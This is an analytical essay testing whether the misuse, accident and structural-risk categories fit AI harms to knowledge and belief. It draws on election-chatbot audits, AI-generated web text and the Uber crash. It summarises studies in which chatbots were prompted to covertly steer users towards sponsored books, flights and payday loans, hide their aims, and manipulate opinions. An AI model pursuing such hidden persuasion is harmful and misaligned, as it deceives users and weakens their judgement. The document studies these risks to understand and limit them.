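# Misuse, accident and structural risk: do the three categories fit the harms AI does to what people know and believe?

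## The three categories and the information harms they are asked to sort

Researchers and policymakers sort the harms artificial intelligence may cause into misuse, accident and structural risk. Misuse is harm someone causes by using an AI system for an unethical, typically malicious, purpose. An accident is harm from an AI system behaving in a way its makers and operators did not intend. Structural risk arises from incentives and surroundings, so changing one agent's behaviour would leave it largely unchanged. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) set out the three together in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay for the law and security site Lawfare, and official reports have since adopted versions of the split. The essay's main examples were weapons, self-driving cars and nuclear deterrence, and it mentions harms to knowledge and belief only in passing. These harms include chatbots that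 persuade covertly, answers that lean towards one product or party, falsehoods planted for a model to find, and people losing the habit of judging for themselves.

A single mistaken belief shows why such harms are awkward to sort. In the autumn of 2026, an American voter might have thought that Election Day was Wednesday, November 4, when it was Tuesday, November 3.

Someone may have spread the wrong election date on purpose, a tactic that predates chatbots. In CNN's *Social media companies remove posts spreading disinformation about Election Day*, an election official describes a post claiming that rain had moved the vote to Wednesday. Axios' *Voter suppression misinformation spikes on Election Day* (2020) covered an FBI investigation into robocalls that falsely told people they could vote the next day. A propagandist can now use a language model to write the same lie in a thousand different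 ways.

A chatbot may also have got the date wrong without anyone lying. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put 20 questions about each of ten US states to six leading models in English and Spanish, collecting 2,400 answers. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 6% were inaccurate and another 6% were out of date. The auditors ran each question only once. They also chose the states partly because election rules there had recently changed, so the national error rate may well be lower.

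Or the voter may have read the date on an unremarkable website. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable webpages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. If a few hundred small sites use a model to write their "how to vote" pages, some pages will be wrong, and other sites and chatbots may repeat the errors without anyone lying or even noticing. This is the least likely route for a date as well publicised as Election Day. Government sources made up 60% of the citations in the audit's answers to ordinary questions, and Visokay and colleagues found machine text much rarer on .gov domains than on .com. The route is easier to imagine for a county's rules on returning another person's ballot.

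### The parties and the harm

The voter who turns up on Wednesday misses the chance to vote in every version of the story, so telling the versions apart requires names for the people and organisations involved. The developer is the organisation that trains a model. The deployer puts the model into a product and sets its instructions, usually through a system prompt, a standing text that the user normally does not see. The user converses with the product or gives it a task, and the model produces the words. There is often also an audience, people who read or hear the output and may never have used the system. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, similarly distinguishes end users from affected people who have no direct contact with a system, because the groups differ in how responsible and how vulnerable they are.

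One company can hold two of these places, as Meta does, having trained Muse Spark and also running the chatbot. A voter's place can vary too. A voter who asks the chatbot for the date is its user, while one who picks up a propagandist's robocall is part of the audience, and the propagandist is the user. The chain also affects how widely a piece of evidence applies. De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of their six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack the system prompts and election safeguards of the consumer products. For those five, the results describe the developer's model better than the product a deployer offers voters.

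Epistemic harm is damage to what people know, to how well they can form beliefs, or to the shared sources they rely on. This definition is close to that of *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which counts as epistemic risks the ways AI might leave people collectively with less accurate beliefs, poorer reasoning and a less healthy supply of information. Philosophers often use the phrase more narrowly. *Against Epistemic Harm* (Meluvor, 2025) traces that usage to Miranda Fricker's 2007 book on epistemic injustice, where the central victim is a speaker whom prejudiced listeners refuse to believe. In the same passage, Fricker sets aside harm to the hearer and to "the epistemic system", which matter most when the speaker is a machine.

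A falsehood can damage both one person's knowledge and the sources that everyone uses. Blake-Turner (2020), in *Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment*, sets out a mechanism for each. On the theory of knowledge that Blake-Turner adopts, a person knows a claim if and only if they are in a position to rule out every relevant alternative to it, and an alternative becomes relevant once something draws attention to it. Suppose a voter knows that the election is on Tuesday and then reads a post saying it has moved to Wednesday. If nothing in their evidence rules out a change of date, they no longer know that the election is on Tuesday, even if they don't believe the post.

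One objection is that if knowledge were this fragile, any stranger at a bus station could destroy it. Blake-Turner replies that most people have enough background evidence to dismiss the stranger, and that people without that evidence do lose something. For example, a voter who knows that federal law fixes the election date would still know the date after hearing the stranger, but a first-time voter may not.

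The larger damage is to what Blake-Turner calls the epistemic environment, meaning the experts, instruments, concepts and habits of trust that make knowledge easier or harder for a community to get. False stories put more alternatives into circulation, wear down confidence in what other people report, and lead readers to doubt more widely. The environment deteriorates even if this doubt is a rational response to it. Blake-Turner admits to knowing of only anecdotal evidence for the loss of confidence, so that part of the account is a plausible conjecture. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, raises a related worry that AI agents might contaminate the "epistemic commons", the primary sources of ground truth that both people and agents draw on.

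Neither mechanism depends on motive. Blake-Turner's argument requires only that a story supply an alternative to something the reader might know, and a chatbot's unintended error does that as well as a lie does. Misuse, accident and structural risk therefore classify harms by their cause, and the epistemic harm may be identical in all three.

### What the 2019 essay argued

When the essay appeared in February 2019, analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that misuse risks "entail the possibility that people use AI in an unethical manner", and that the clearest cases involve malice. They mention deepfakes (realistic synthetic video, images or audio), which someone might use for political disruption, and drones, which might serve as improvised bombs. The definition also covers unethical use without malice, which could include a firm that uses a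 chatbot to deceive customers for profit.

They define accident risks as involving harms "arising from AI systems behaving in unintended ways", and the typical example is a self-driving car that misunderstands its environment and crashes. They do not specify whose intentions count. The omission hardly matters for a car and its engineers, but it matters a good deal for a chatbot whose developer, deployer and user may all want different things. A workable definition has to name the relevant people, who here are the makers and operators of the system.

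Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the misuse and accident categories both tend to "focus only on the last step in a causal chain". Analysts look at the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, and then aim their remedies at that same step: ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals. The chain that leads to a harm is often much longer, with more places to intervene.

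Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as their example. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to the outbreak because interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but their point requires only that a technology could do great damage without misuse or accident.

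So they add a structural perspective, which looks at the situation in which people make decisions. AI can change that situation. If better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system. The situation can also change AI, as when competition pushes a company to accept dangers it would otherwise avoid. Several of the questions they want analysts to ask also apply easily to information, such as whether a technology increases uncertainty or misunderstanding and whether it creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm. They offer the structural perspective as a complement to the other two, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a separate category of structural risk would have vague boundaries.

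### The one-agent test

The perspectives also differ in what they suggest a policymaker should change. The misuse perspective focuses on a malicious individual, whose motives, incentives or access to the technology could be different. The accident perspective focuses on an engineer, who could be more patient, competent or cautious. In both cases, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, changing a single agent's behaviour could significantly reduce the chance of harm. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would barely affect the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

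This contrast leads to the one-agent test, which is whether a change in a single agent's behaviour would have greatly reduced the chance of the harm. Let *p* be the chance of the harm as things stand, and *p*ᵢ its chance if agent *i* alone behaves differently. If *p*ᵢ is far below *p* for at least one agent, the harm counts as a misuse or an accident. If *p*ᵢ is close to *p* for every agent, the harm is structural. The test does not separate misuse from accident, because that distinction depends on what the agent was trying to do.

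Some epistemic harms are easy to classify with this test. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received robocalls in which a synthetic copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls were misuse, because their purpose was to mislead and they would not have happened without the political consultant who commissioned them. Muse Spark's wrong date for Election Day was an accident, because the error served no evident interest of Meta's and Meta could have fixed it alone.

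The usual candidate for structural epistemic harm is the spread of machine-written text across the web. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages containing such text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Nearly four-fifths of the increase since December 2021 came from the least connected parts of the web, made up of the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. They include a Swedish rabbit breeder's site and one for a dog-walking service in Louisville. Removing any one of these sites would not noticeably change the web.

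Estimates of the change depend on the method. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), puts the share at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and at over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Pew researchers counted the pages that one detection tool flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for their detectors' errors.

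It is less certain how much harm this volume does, since a machine-written page may be accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that no single deployment undermines shared knowledge but that the collective effect does. Page counts cannot establish that, though evidence about content comes closer. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes one such study, of websites in the Internet Archive. Another concern is what will feed the models if people stop creating knowledge independent of them, a question quoted in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), which puts the AI share of new English-language articles at around half since early 2025.

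The test is also imprecise, because "greatly reduced" is a matter of degree and the result can change with how broadly one describes the harm. De la Fuente and colleagues asked the six models how Arizona voters can fix a ballot signature that officials cannot verify. Every model except Google's Gemini gave an outdated deadline of five business days after the election instead of the current five calendar days. A correction by one developer would have prevented the harm if it is described as one voter's missed deadline, but if it is described as chatbots misinforming Arizona voters about the deadline, the same correction leaves four models wrong and the harm looks structural.

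Yet the auditors suspect that all five models made the error because there was too little current, easily found information, and they advise election officials to treat their websites as a direct input to AI accuracy. One state office might correct all five models by publishing a clearer page. That office is also a single agent, although it neither trained nor deployed a model, so an analyst who applies the test only to developers, deployers and users would miss it.

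### A crash in two categories

Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose an example that falls under two categories, accident and structural risk. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, relying on later investigations, wrote that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but the career and market pressures would have remained.

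The official findings, published nine months after the essay, complicate its account. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Critics of the vision system were therefore partly right. The design also ruled out emergency braking to soften a collision and relied on the human operator, who was looking at a phone, to step in.

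The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, both of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed insufficient supervision of vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". His description is very close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint.

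The one-agent test does not settle the matter, because its answer depends on which agent is changed. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, so it counts as an accident. But a different engineer under the same pressures would probably also have left the brake off. If Uber is treated as a single agent, the answer changes again, because a company with a sounder safety culture might have prevented the crash. The board put the operator first among the causes but addressed all six of its new recommendations to others: the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators, and Uber.

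### Four tests of a classification

Overlap between categories is a defect only if they are meant to be mutually exclusive, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe never required that of their perspectives. People who use the three labels to count incidents or assign duties do need mutually exclusive categories. Four tests are reasonable for a classification used for those purposes.

Each harm should fit exactly one category. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of publicly reported incidents, sorts 41 harms, each into exactly one high-level group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* adopted this requirement because experts cannot sensibly rate overlapping risks against each other. Under the three-way scheme, the Uber crash does not fit exactly one category, and the Arizona deadline does so only if the analyst first specifies how wide the harm is.

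Every harm should also fit some category. Existing lists have gaps. The incident study had to add "overburdening ecosystems" after magazines reported receiving so many low-grade AI-generated submissions that editors closed their online portals. A scheme can pass this test too easily if one category is loose enough to hold whatever doesn't fit the others. If "structural" comes to mean any harm with no obvious culprit, the scheme will cover every harm but explain little about them.

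Different people given the same facts should put a harm in the same category. De la Fuente and colleagues checked for this kind of agreement in their own coding of chatbot answers by having analysts independently review a sample of 300 responses and compare their judgements with the original codes. Agreement was fairly easy to reach in their task, because a coder can check an election date against an official website. There is no comparable reference for what a company intended when it trained a model, and the distinction between misuse and accident depends on that intention.

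Last, the category should point to a remedy or to a responsible party. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to assessing the risks of language model applications, recommends keeping fine distinctions only where they support different mitigation strategies. The information systems researcher Robert Nickerson and colleagues set a similar requirement when they ask that a taxonomy be explanatory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adopts that quality from them, along with concise, robust, comprehensive and extendible. In the case of the voter with the wrong date, classifying the harm as misuse would lead investigators to whoever placed the calls, and classifying it as an accident would lead to a correction request to Meta. Classifying it as structural identifies no responsible party. For such cases, Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose coordinated change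 through shared norms and institutions, which they concede would need an agreed definition of the problem, a means of monitoring, and credible penalties for those who do not comply.

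## Misuse and chatbots set to persuade by the company that deploys them

The New Hampshire robocalls are an easy case of misuse. The political consultant behind them was a user from outside the company that made the tool, and had a bad purpose, keeping people from voting. The use also departed from what the tool is for, since voice-cloning companies do not sell their software for impersonating presidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition does not require such a departure, but the word "misuse" suggests one, and a classification from Google DeepMind requires that misuse go against the developer's intention.

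Suppose an online bookshop sets up a chatbot to steer customers towards titles that publishers have paid to promote. The user, in the usual sense, is the customer, who is the target and has done nothing wrong. The bookshop also uses the model, but as its deployer. It wants to sell books, which is hardly malicious, although its method may be unfair. The chatbot is serving its purpose, because the bookshop decides what that purpose is.

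The developer's intentions may not show whether such a use is misuse either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of advertising in chatbots, noted that neither Google nor OpenAI forbade the use of its language models for personalised advertising, and that both encouraged commercial uses. If the same company develops and deploys the chatbot, there is no separate developer whose intentions it could violate.

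Misuse fits better than the other two categories. The steering is not an accident, because the bookshop wants it, and it is not structural by the one-agent test, because the bookshop could stop it by deleting a few lines of text. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists influence and manipulation among the risks from malicious use. But the usual defences against misuse, refusing dangerous requests and closing abusive accounts, target the person who types. Here that person is a customer asking for a good thriller, which the developer has no reason to refuse.

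### How a deployer tunes a chatbot

The easiest way for a company to make its chatbot persuade users is through the system prompt. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the role of booking assistant on a flight website and mentioned in the system prompt that the site had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model had two flights on comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, recommended the expensive flight in 47% of trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53%. When the researchers had other AI models judge the same replies from the open-weight models, the rate was 65% or 71%, depending on the judge.

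A deployer can also change the information a model receives without changing the model itself. A shopping chatbot typically calls a search tool, which returns a handful of products for the model to present. The deployer controls that tool and can put sponsored products at the top of the list. The model may then describe every product fairly and still help promote the sponsored ones.

The most laborious method is further training on whether users were convinced. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried this on political opinions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025). An earlier version, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, explains the procedure. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o argued for a political position, and recorded how far each participant's opinion moved. They used this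 data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. In later conversations, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect.

With the reward model choosing among its draft replies, a small open model that can run on a laptop moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale instead of about 6, matching a much larger commercial model from August 2024. Training a model to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier dialogues produced no significant gain. Commercial models gained less from the reward model, 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

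Across three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. Making the model larger or giving it information about the listener mattered less. The most persuasive prompt told the model to argue with facts and evidence, and models that made more checkable claims in a conversation persuaded more people. The researchers checked 466,769 of those claims and found that where training or prompting made the models more persuasive, it also made them less accurate.

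That loss of accuracy makes these cases harder to classify. A deployer who rewards a model for changing minds intends the persuasion but may neither want nor expect the errors. Under the definitions of misuse and accident, the persuasion could count as misuse and the errors count as an accident, although both come from the same training run and reach the listener in the same sentence.

### A ladder of instructions

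The point where misuse begins is easier to find in bookselling than in politics, because people disagree about which political aims are good. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 American readers of e-books and let each choose one title from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. One group used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, under progressively more aggressive instructions.

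| What the participant used | What the researchers did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Put sponsored books at the top, unlabelled | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement | Put sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | Told the model to push sponsored books and never disclose this | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, labelled persuasion | Told the model to push them, but labelled the books and warned participants | 55.5% | 35.1% |
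| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | Told the model to push them without letting participants notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and the scores are low mainly because so few people noticed any. In the persuasion group, 22.3% reported some bias, and they were usually right about which book the chatbot was promoting.

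The experiment had no baseline chatbot that gave neutral advice. The nearest substitute is random choice, which would lead people to pick sponsored products 20% of the time. People using the search page did not pick them significantly more often than that. People using the placement chatbot did, but their rate did not differ significantly from the search page's, so the conversational format seems to have added little by itself. The large increase came when Salvi and colleagues told the model to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products".

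The models did this more by neglecting the other books than by lying. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and used far more superlatives. They attached caveats to the other books or dismissed them in a flat phrase, and these two tactics predicted a sponsored choice more strongly than any kind of praise did. Demonstrably false praise was rare, and it was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the rest. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the experiment cannot prove that the tactics caused the choices.

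The 5.7-point drop with labels was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a drop of up to 15 points. The labelled and concealed groups took part about two weeks after the others, which makes the comparison slightly weaker than one within a single experiment.

Concealment made the chatbot less effective. To avoid suspicion, the researchers told the model to describe all the books at similar length, so it could not neglect the competing books as much. Even so, the concealed chatbot persuaded far more people than placement did, and only 14.6% of its users reported any bias.

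The persuasion and concealed persuasion groups differed less than their names suggest, because Salvi and colleagues forbade disclosure in both. The model was told not to disclose its aim in the persuasion group, and in the concealed group it also had to avoid giving that aim away. The instructions for both groups said that participants had consented to deception, which a real shop could not truthfully write. That statement probably does not explain the results, since the models used almost the same tactics in the labelled group, whose instructions did not include it.

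### Where on the ladder misuse begins

Whether setting a chatbot to persuade counts as misuse depends on what separates manipulation from other persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats persuasion as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) put more weight on hiddenness. They say manipulation involves working covertly towards an aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

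If failing to disclose that sponsored products come first were enough to count as misuse, a good deal of online retail would qualify. Salvi and colleagues did not tell participants that sponsored books came first on the search page or in the placement chatbot, and they designed the search page to mimic paid placement on sites such as Amazon and Google Shopping. Participants could also still compare the books using fair descriptions, and their choices barely changed.

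Undisclosed persuasion is a better place to draw the line. At that level and above, the sponsor's interest shapes the descriptions that customers use to compare books. A customer who asked for advice gets a sales pitch and cannot tell the difference. Both accounts of manipulation apply, because the aim is hidden and the lopsided descriptions weaken the customer's judgement.

One objection to drawing the line at disclosure is that labelled persuasion had nearly the same effect, so the two practices seem to do about equal damage. That is right about the damage, but a shop that labels its promotions has given customers fair warning, which bears on what the shop has done wrong even if most customers ignore the label. Still, a regulator who cared more about protecting customers' judgement than about blaming shops would have little reason to stop at requiring labels.

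Motive and effect again give different rankings. The instruction to avoid detection is the clearest evidence of a bad purpose, yet it produced the weakest of the three persuasion results. Concealed persuasion would therefore rank first of the three by what the deployer intended, but last by how many choices changed.

The bookshop's aim of selling sponsored books is legitimate, but undisclosed persuasion is a wrong way to pursue it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's phrase about using AI in an unethical manner covers that method. A definition that requires an unethical purpose covers it only if deceiving the customer counts as part of the purpose.

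### Ordering manipulation and setting a hidden goal

If misuse depends on the deployer's intent, it should matter whether the deployer ordered manipulation or only set a goal that led to it. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies that allow this comparison, covering public policy, investments and dietary supplements. They had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. For one group, the researchers instructed Gemini 3 Pro, in its system prompt, to use specific manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For another group, they gave the model a hidden goal but prescribed no tactics, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a chatbot.

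The researchers then used an AI judge to check the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt included an instruction to manipulate and in 8.8% when it included only the goal.

On public policy, however, both chatbots outperformed the cards at changing opinions and getting people to agree to sign a petition, and they did not differ significantly from each other, though this does not prove that their effects were equal. Results on the other topics were more mixed. On investments, the chatbot told to manipulate was better at strengthening views that people already held. On supplements, it was better at reversing people's preferences, while the chatbot given only a goal did worse than the cards at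 strengthening existing ones.

The public policy result is awkward for a test based on intention. On a strict version of the test, a deployer misuses the model only if it orders manipulation, so the verdict depends mostly on how carefully the deployer words its prompt. A deployer could set a hidden goal, add a sentence against deception, and not count as misusing the model. Roughly one reply in eleven would still contain a manipulative cue, and, as far as the study could tell, opinions would shift about as much as if the deployer had ordered manipulation.

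A looser version would count the hidden goal itself as the bad intention. That covers both deployers, but also some with sympathetic aims. Shen and colleagues gave some of their chatbots hidden goals that were meant to serve the user's wellbeing. A health service might similarly want its chatbot to talk people out of smoking without disclosing that aim. Few people would call this misuse. If only harmful hidden goals count, though, the analyst must again judge the deployer's purposes.

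Intention is still a fair guide to how a deployer treats people. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to subvert a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which requires that the person's beliefs or actions change to their detriment. The measured rate of manipulative cues, their proxy for process harm, more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate people, but the outcomes did not reliably change. An intention test therefore suits someone who objects to the attempt itself, but it works poorly for a rule like the EU's ban on manipulative AI, which applies only where significant harm results or is likely.

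Other findings suggest that manipulative wording is generally a weak sign of influence. In the same public policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, and maligning opponents with more. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss everyday problems with a chatbot and applied several existing detectors of manipulative or deceptive language to the transcripts. Only a general rating of persuasiveness tracked how far people's beliefs had moved, with a correlation of just 0.14. Shen and colleagues also cite work by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which chatbots with only a hidden aim steered people's financial and emotional decisions nearly as well as chatbots using explicit psychological tactics.

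In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) writes that the team "simulated misuse" by explicitly prompting the model to manipulate. The researchers gave that instruction in a system prompt, where a deployer would give it. The company's use of the term therefore covers misuse by a deployer, at least when the instruction is explicit enough.

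### The defence from ordinary commerce

Companies have begun to put advertising into AI products, though not necessarily persuasion of this kind. Maier and colleagues report that Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a "last resort". Research on AI advertising has followed. *LLMAdBench* (2026) is a benchmark of human preferences about advertising inside chatbot replies, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures advertising aimed at AI agents, which search and shop on a person's behalf. The bookshop experiment shows what a deployer could do, but neither Maier's team nor Salvi's reports a commercial chatbot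 running on instructions like those in the experiment.

A shop that adopted such instructions would have a respectable defence. Human sales assistants on commission also promote some products over others, and nobody calls that a misuse of sales assistants. Chatbots are expensive to run, and advertising can fund access for people who would not pay for it themselves. The participants in the bookshop experiment do not seem to have been harmed either. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the chosen book, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

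The market may also limit the damage. Maier and colleagues found that users can avoid sponsored flight recommendations by asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table first and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. Instructions from the operator worked far less well. GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored flight in 26% of trials when the researchers told it in the system prompt to serve only the customer. The researchers expect comparison services to help people who never learn to ask this way, as flight comparison sites did when air fares became hard to compare.

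The analogy with the sales assistant is the weakest part of this defence. Customers know that a sales assistant works for the shop and discount the advice, but more than three-quarters of the people in the persuasion group noticed no bias. Their willingness to keep the book is also weaker evidence than it appears. They did not regret the choice, but they had learned about the other books from a chatbot that disparaged them, so they could not know what they had missed. The 5-point drop after the truth came out was small, but the change among people who used the search page was close to zero.

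Market correction works only when customers can shop around and find out about a bad deal in time to avoid the next one. Maier and colleagues concede that this fails for some products. In another of their tests, the user described being in financial distress, and the system prompt told the model to promote its sponsors, payday lenders that make small, short-term loans at very high interest. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted mentions by keyword, and when they checked, fewer than 2% were warnings against the loans. A person who needs money today will not compare offers first, and the recommendation leads directly to the loss.

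GPT-3.5 showed more restraint in a separate test on flights. It recommended the sponsored fare in only 10 to 15% of trials when the user had $500 in total, compared with about 90% when the user had $200,000. Raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference. This older model seems to have taken into account whether the user could afford the flight, yet it promoted a payday lender to a person in distress every time.

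The commercial defence therefore works best against the charge of malice. A bookshop that wants to sell books is not a propagandist, and for cheap goods the material loss may well be trivial. But the defence rests on whether customers are content with what they bought, while epistemic harm concerns how they came to believe it was the best choice. A chatbot can impair a customer's judgement without their noticing and still leave them happy with the book. The defence is even weaker in politics, where there is no purchase to be content with.

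### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

If undisclosed persuasion is wrong because customers mistake a sales pitch for advice, disclosure seems the natural remedy, and the weak result for labels in the bookshop experiment is discouraging. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, suggest that the problem is what such labels disclose. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its prompt, the most persuasive from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, told it to argue with facts and not to reveal its goal. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

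Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label, but by only 6.3 points with the instructions on display. The label failed because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Those who had read the instructions argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

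The results may differ from those of the bookshop experiment because the disclosure was more detailed. Salvi and colleagues told their labelled group that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked which ones, but did not show them how it would do so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed both the aim and the method. They disclosed everything together, however, so their experiment cannot show which part made the difference. Opinions on public policy may also be easier to defend than a casual choice of e-book, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had picked issues on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade.

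This result gives some support to treating persuasion as misuse when it is undisclosed. The chatbot's arguments came from the same prompt in all three groups, so about half of its influence seems to have depended on people not knowing what its operator had told it to do. The other half remained after full disclosure and is harder to call misuse.

This kind of disclosure relies on the deployer to report its own instructions truthfully, and a deployer with something to hide has a reason not to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could not rely on transcripts alone, because manipulative language is a poor predictor of changes in belief. The auditor would also need the system prompt, the rules for ranking products and a record of what the training rewarded, all of which the deployer and the developer currently hold.

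## Accident and slanted answers that no one asked for

An auditor who obtained all of these records might still find no instruction behind a slanted answer. Slant is a systematic lean in a model's answers towards one side, product or view, and a model can pick it up in training without anyone at the company wanting or noticing it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) write in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* that a language model "may be opinionated by accident".

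Whether harm from such a slant is an accident, as it appears to be, depends on what the makers and operators intended. People also disagree about what an unslanted answer would be, and a company's intentions can change while its chatbot's answers stay the same.

### How slant gets into a model

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, and it can absorb whatever views are common there. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*. They asked nine models about 24 political issues, most of them in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. When they asked some questions in the languages of the countries involved, such as Greek and Turkish for the dispute over the Aegean islands, the models tended to support the side whose language was used. Changing the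 language shifted answers more than any other method they tried, including supplying arguments for the opposing side, and they suggest that the training text is the cause.

The next stage teaches the model to answer. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) explains that a model fresh from pre-training might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany. Developers therefore train it on prompts paired with good responses. Research that Timoneda cites found that about 13,000 such pairs, or even 1,000, are enough for a model to follow instructions it has never seen. This means the people who write the examples influence answers on many subjects they never wrote about. If their examples add more caveats to one party's claims than to the other's, the model may do the same on those subjects too.

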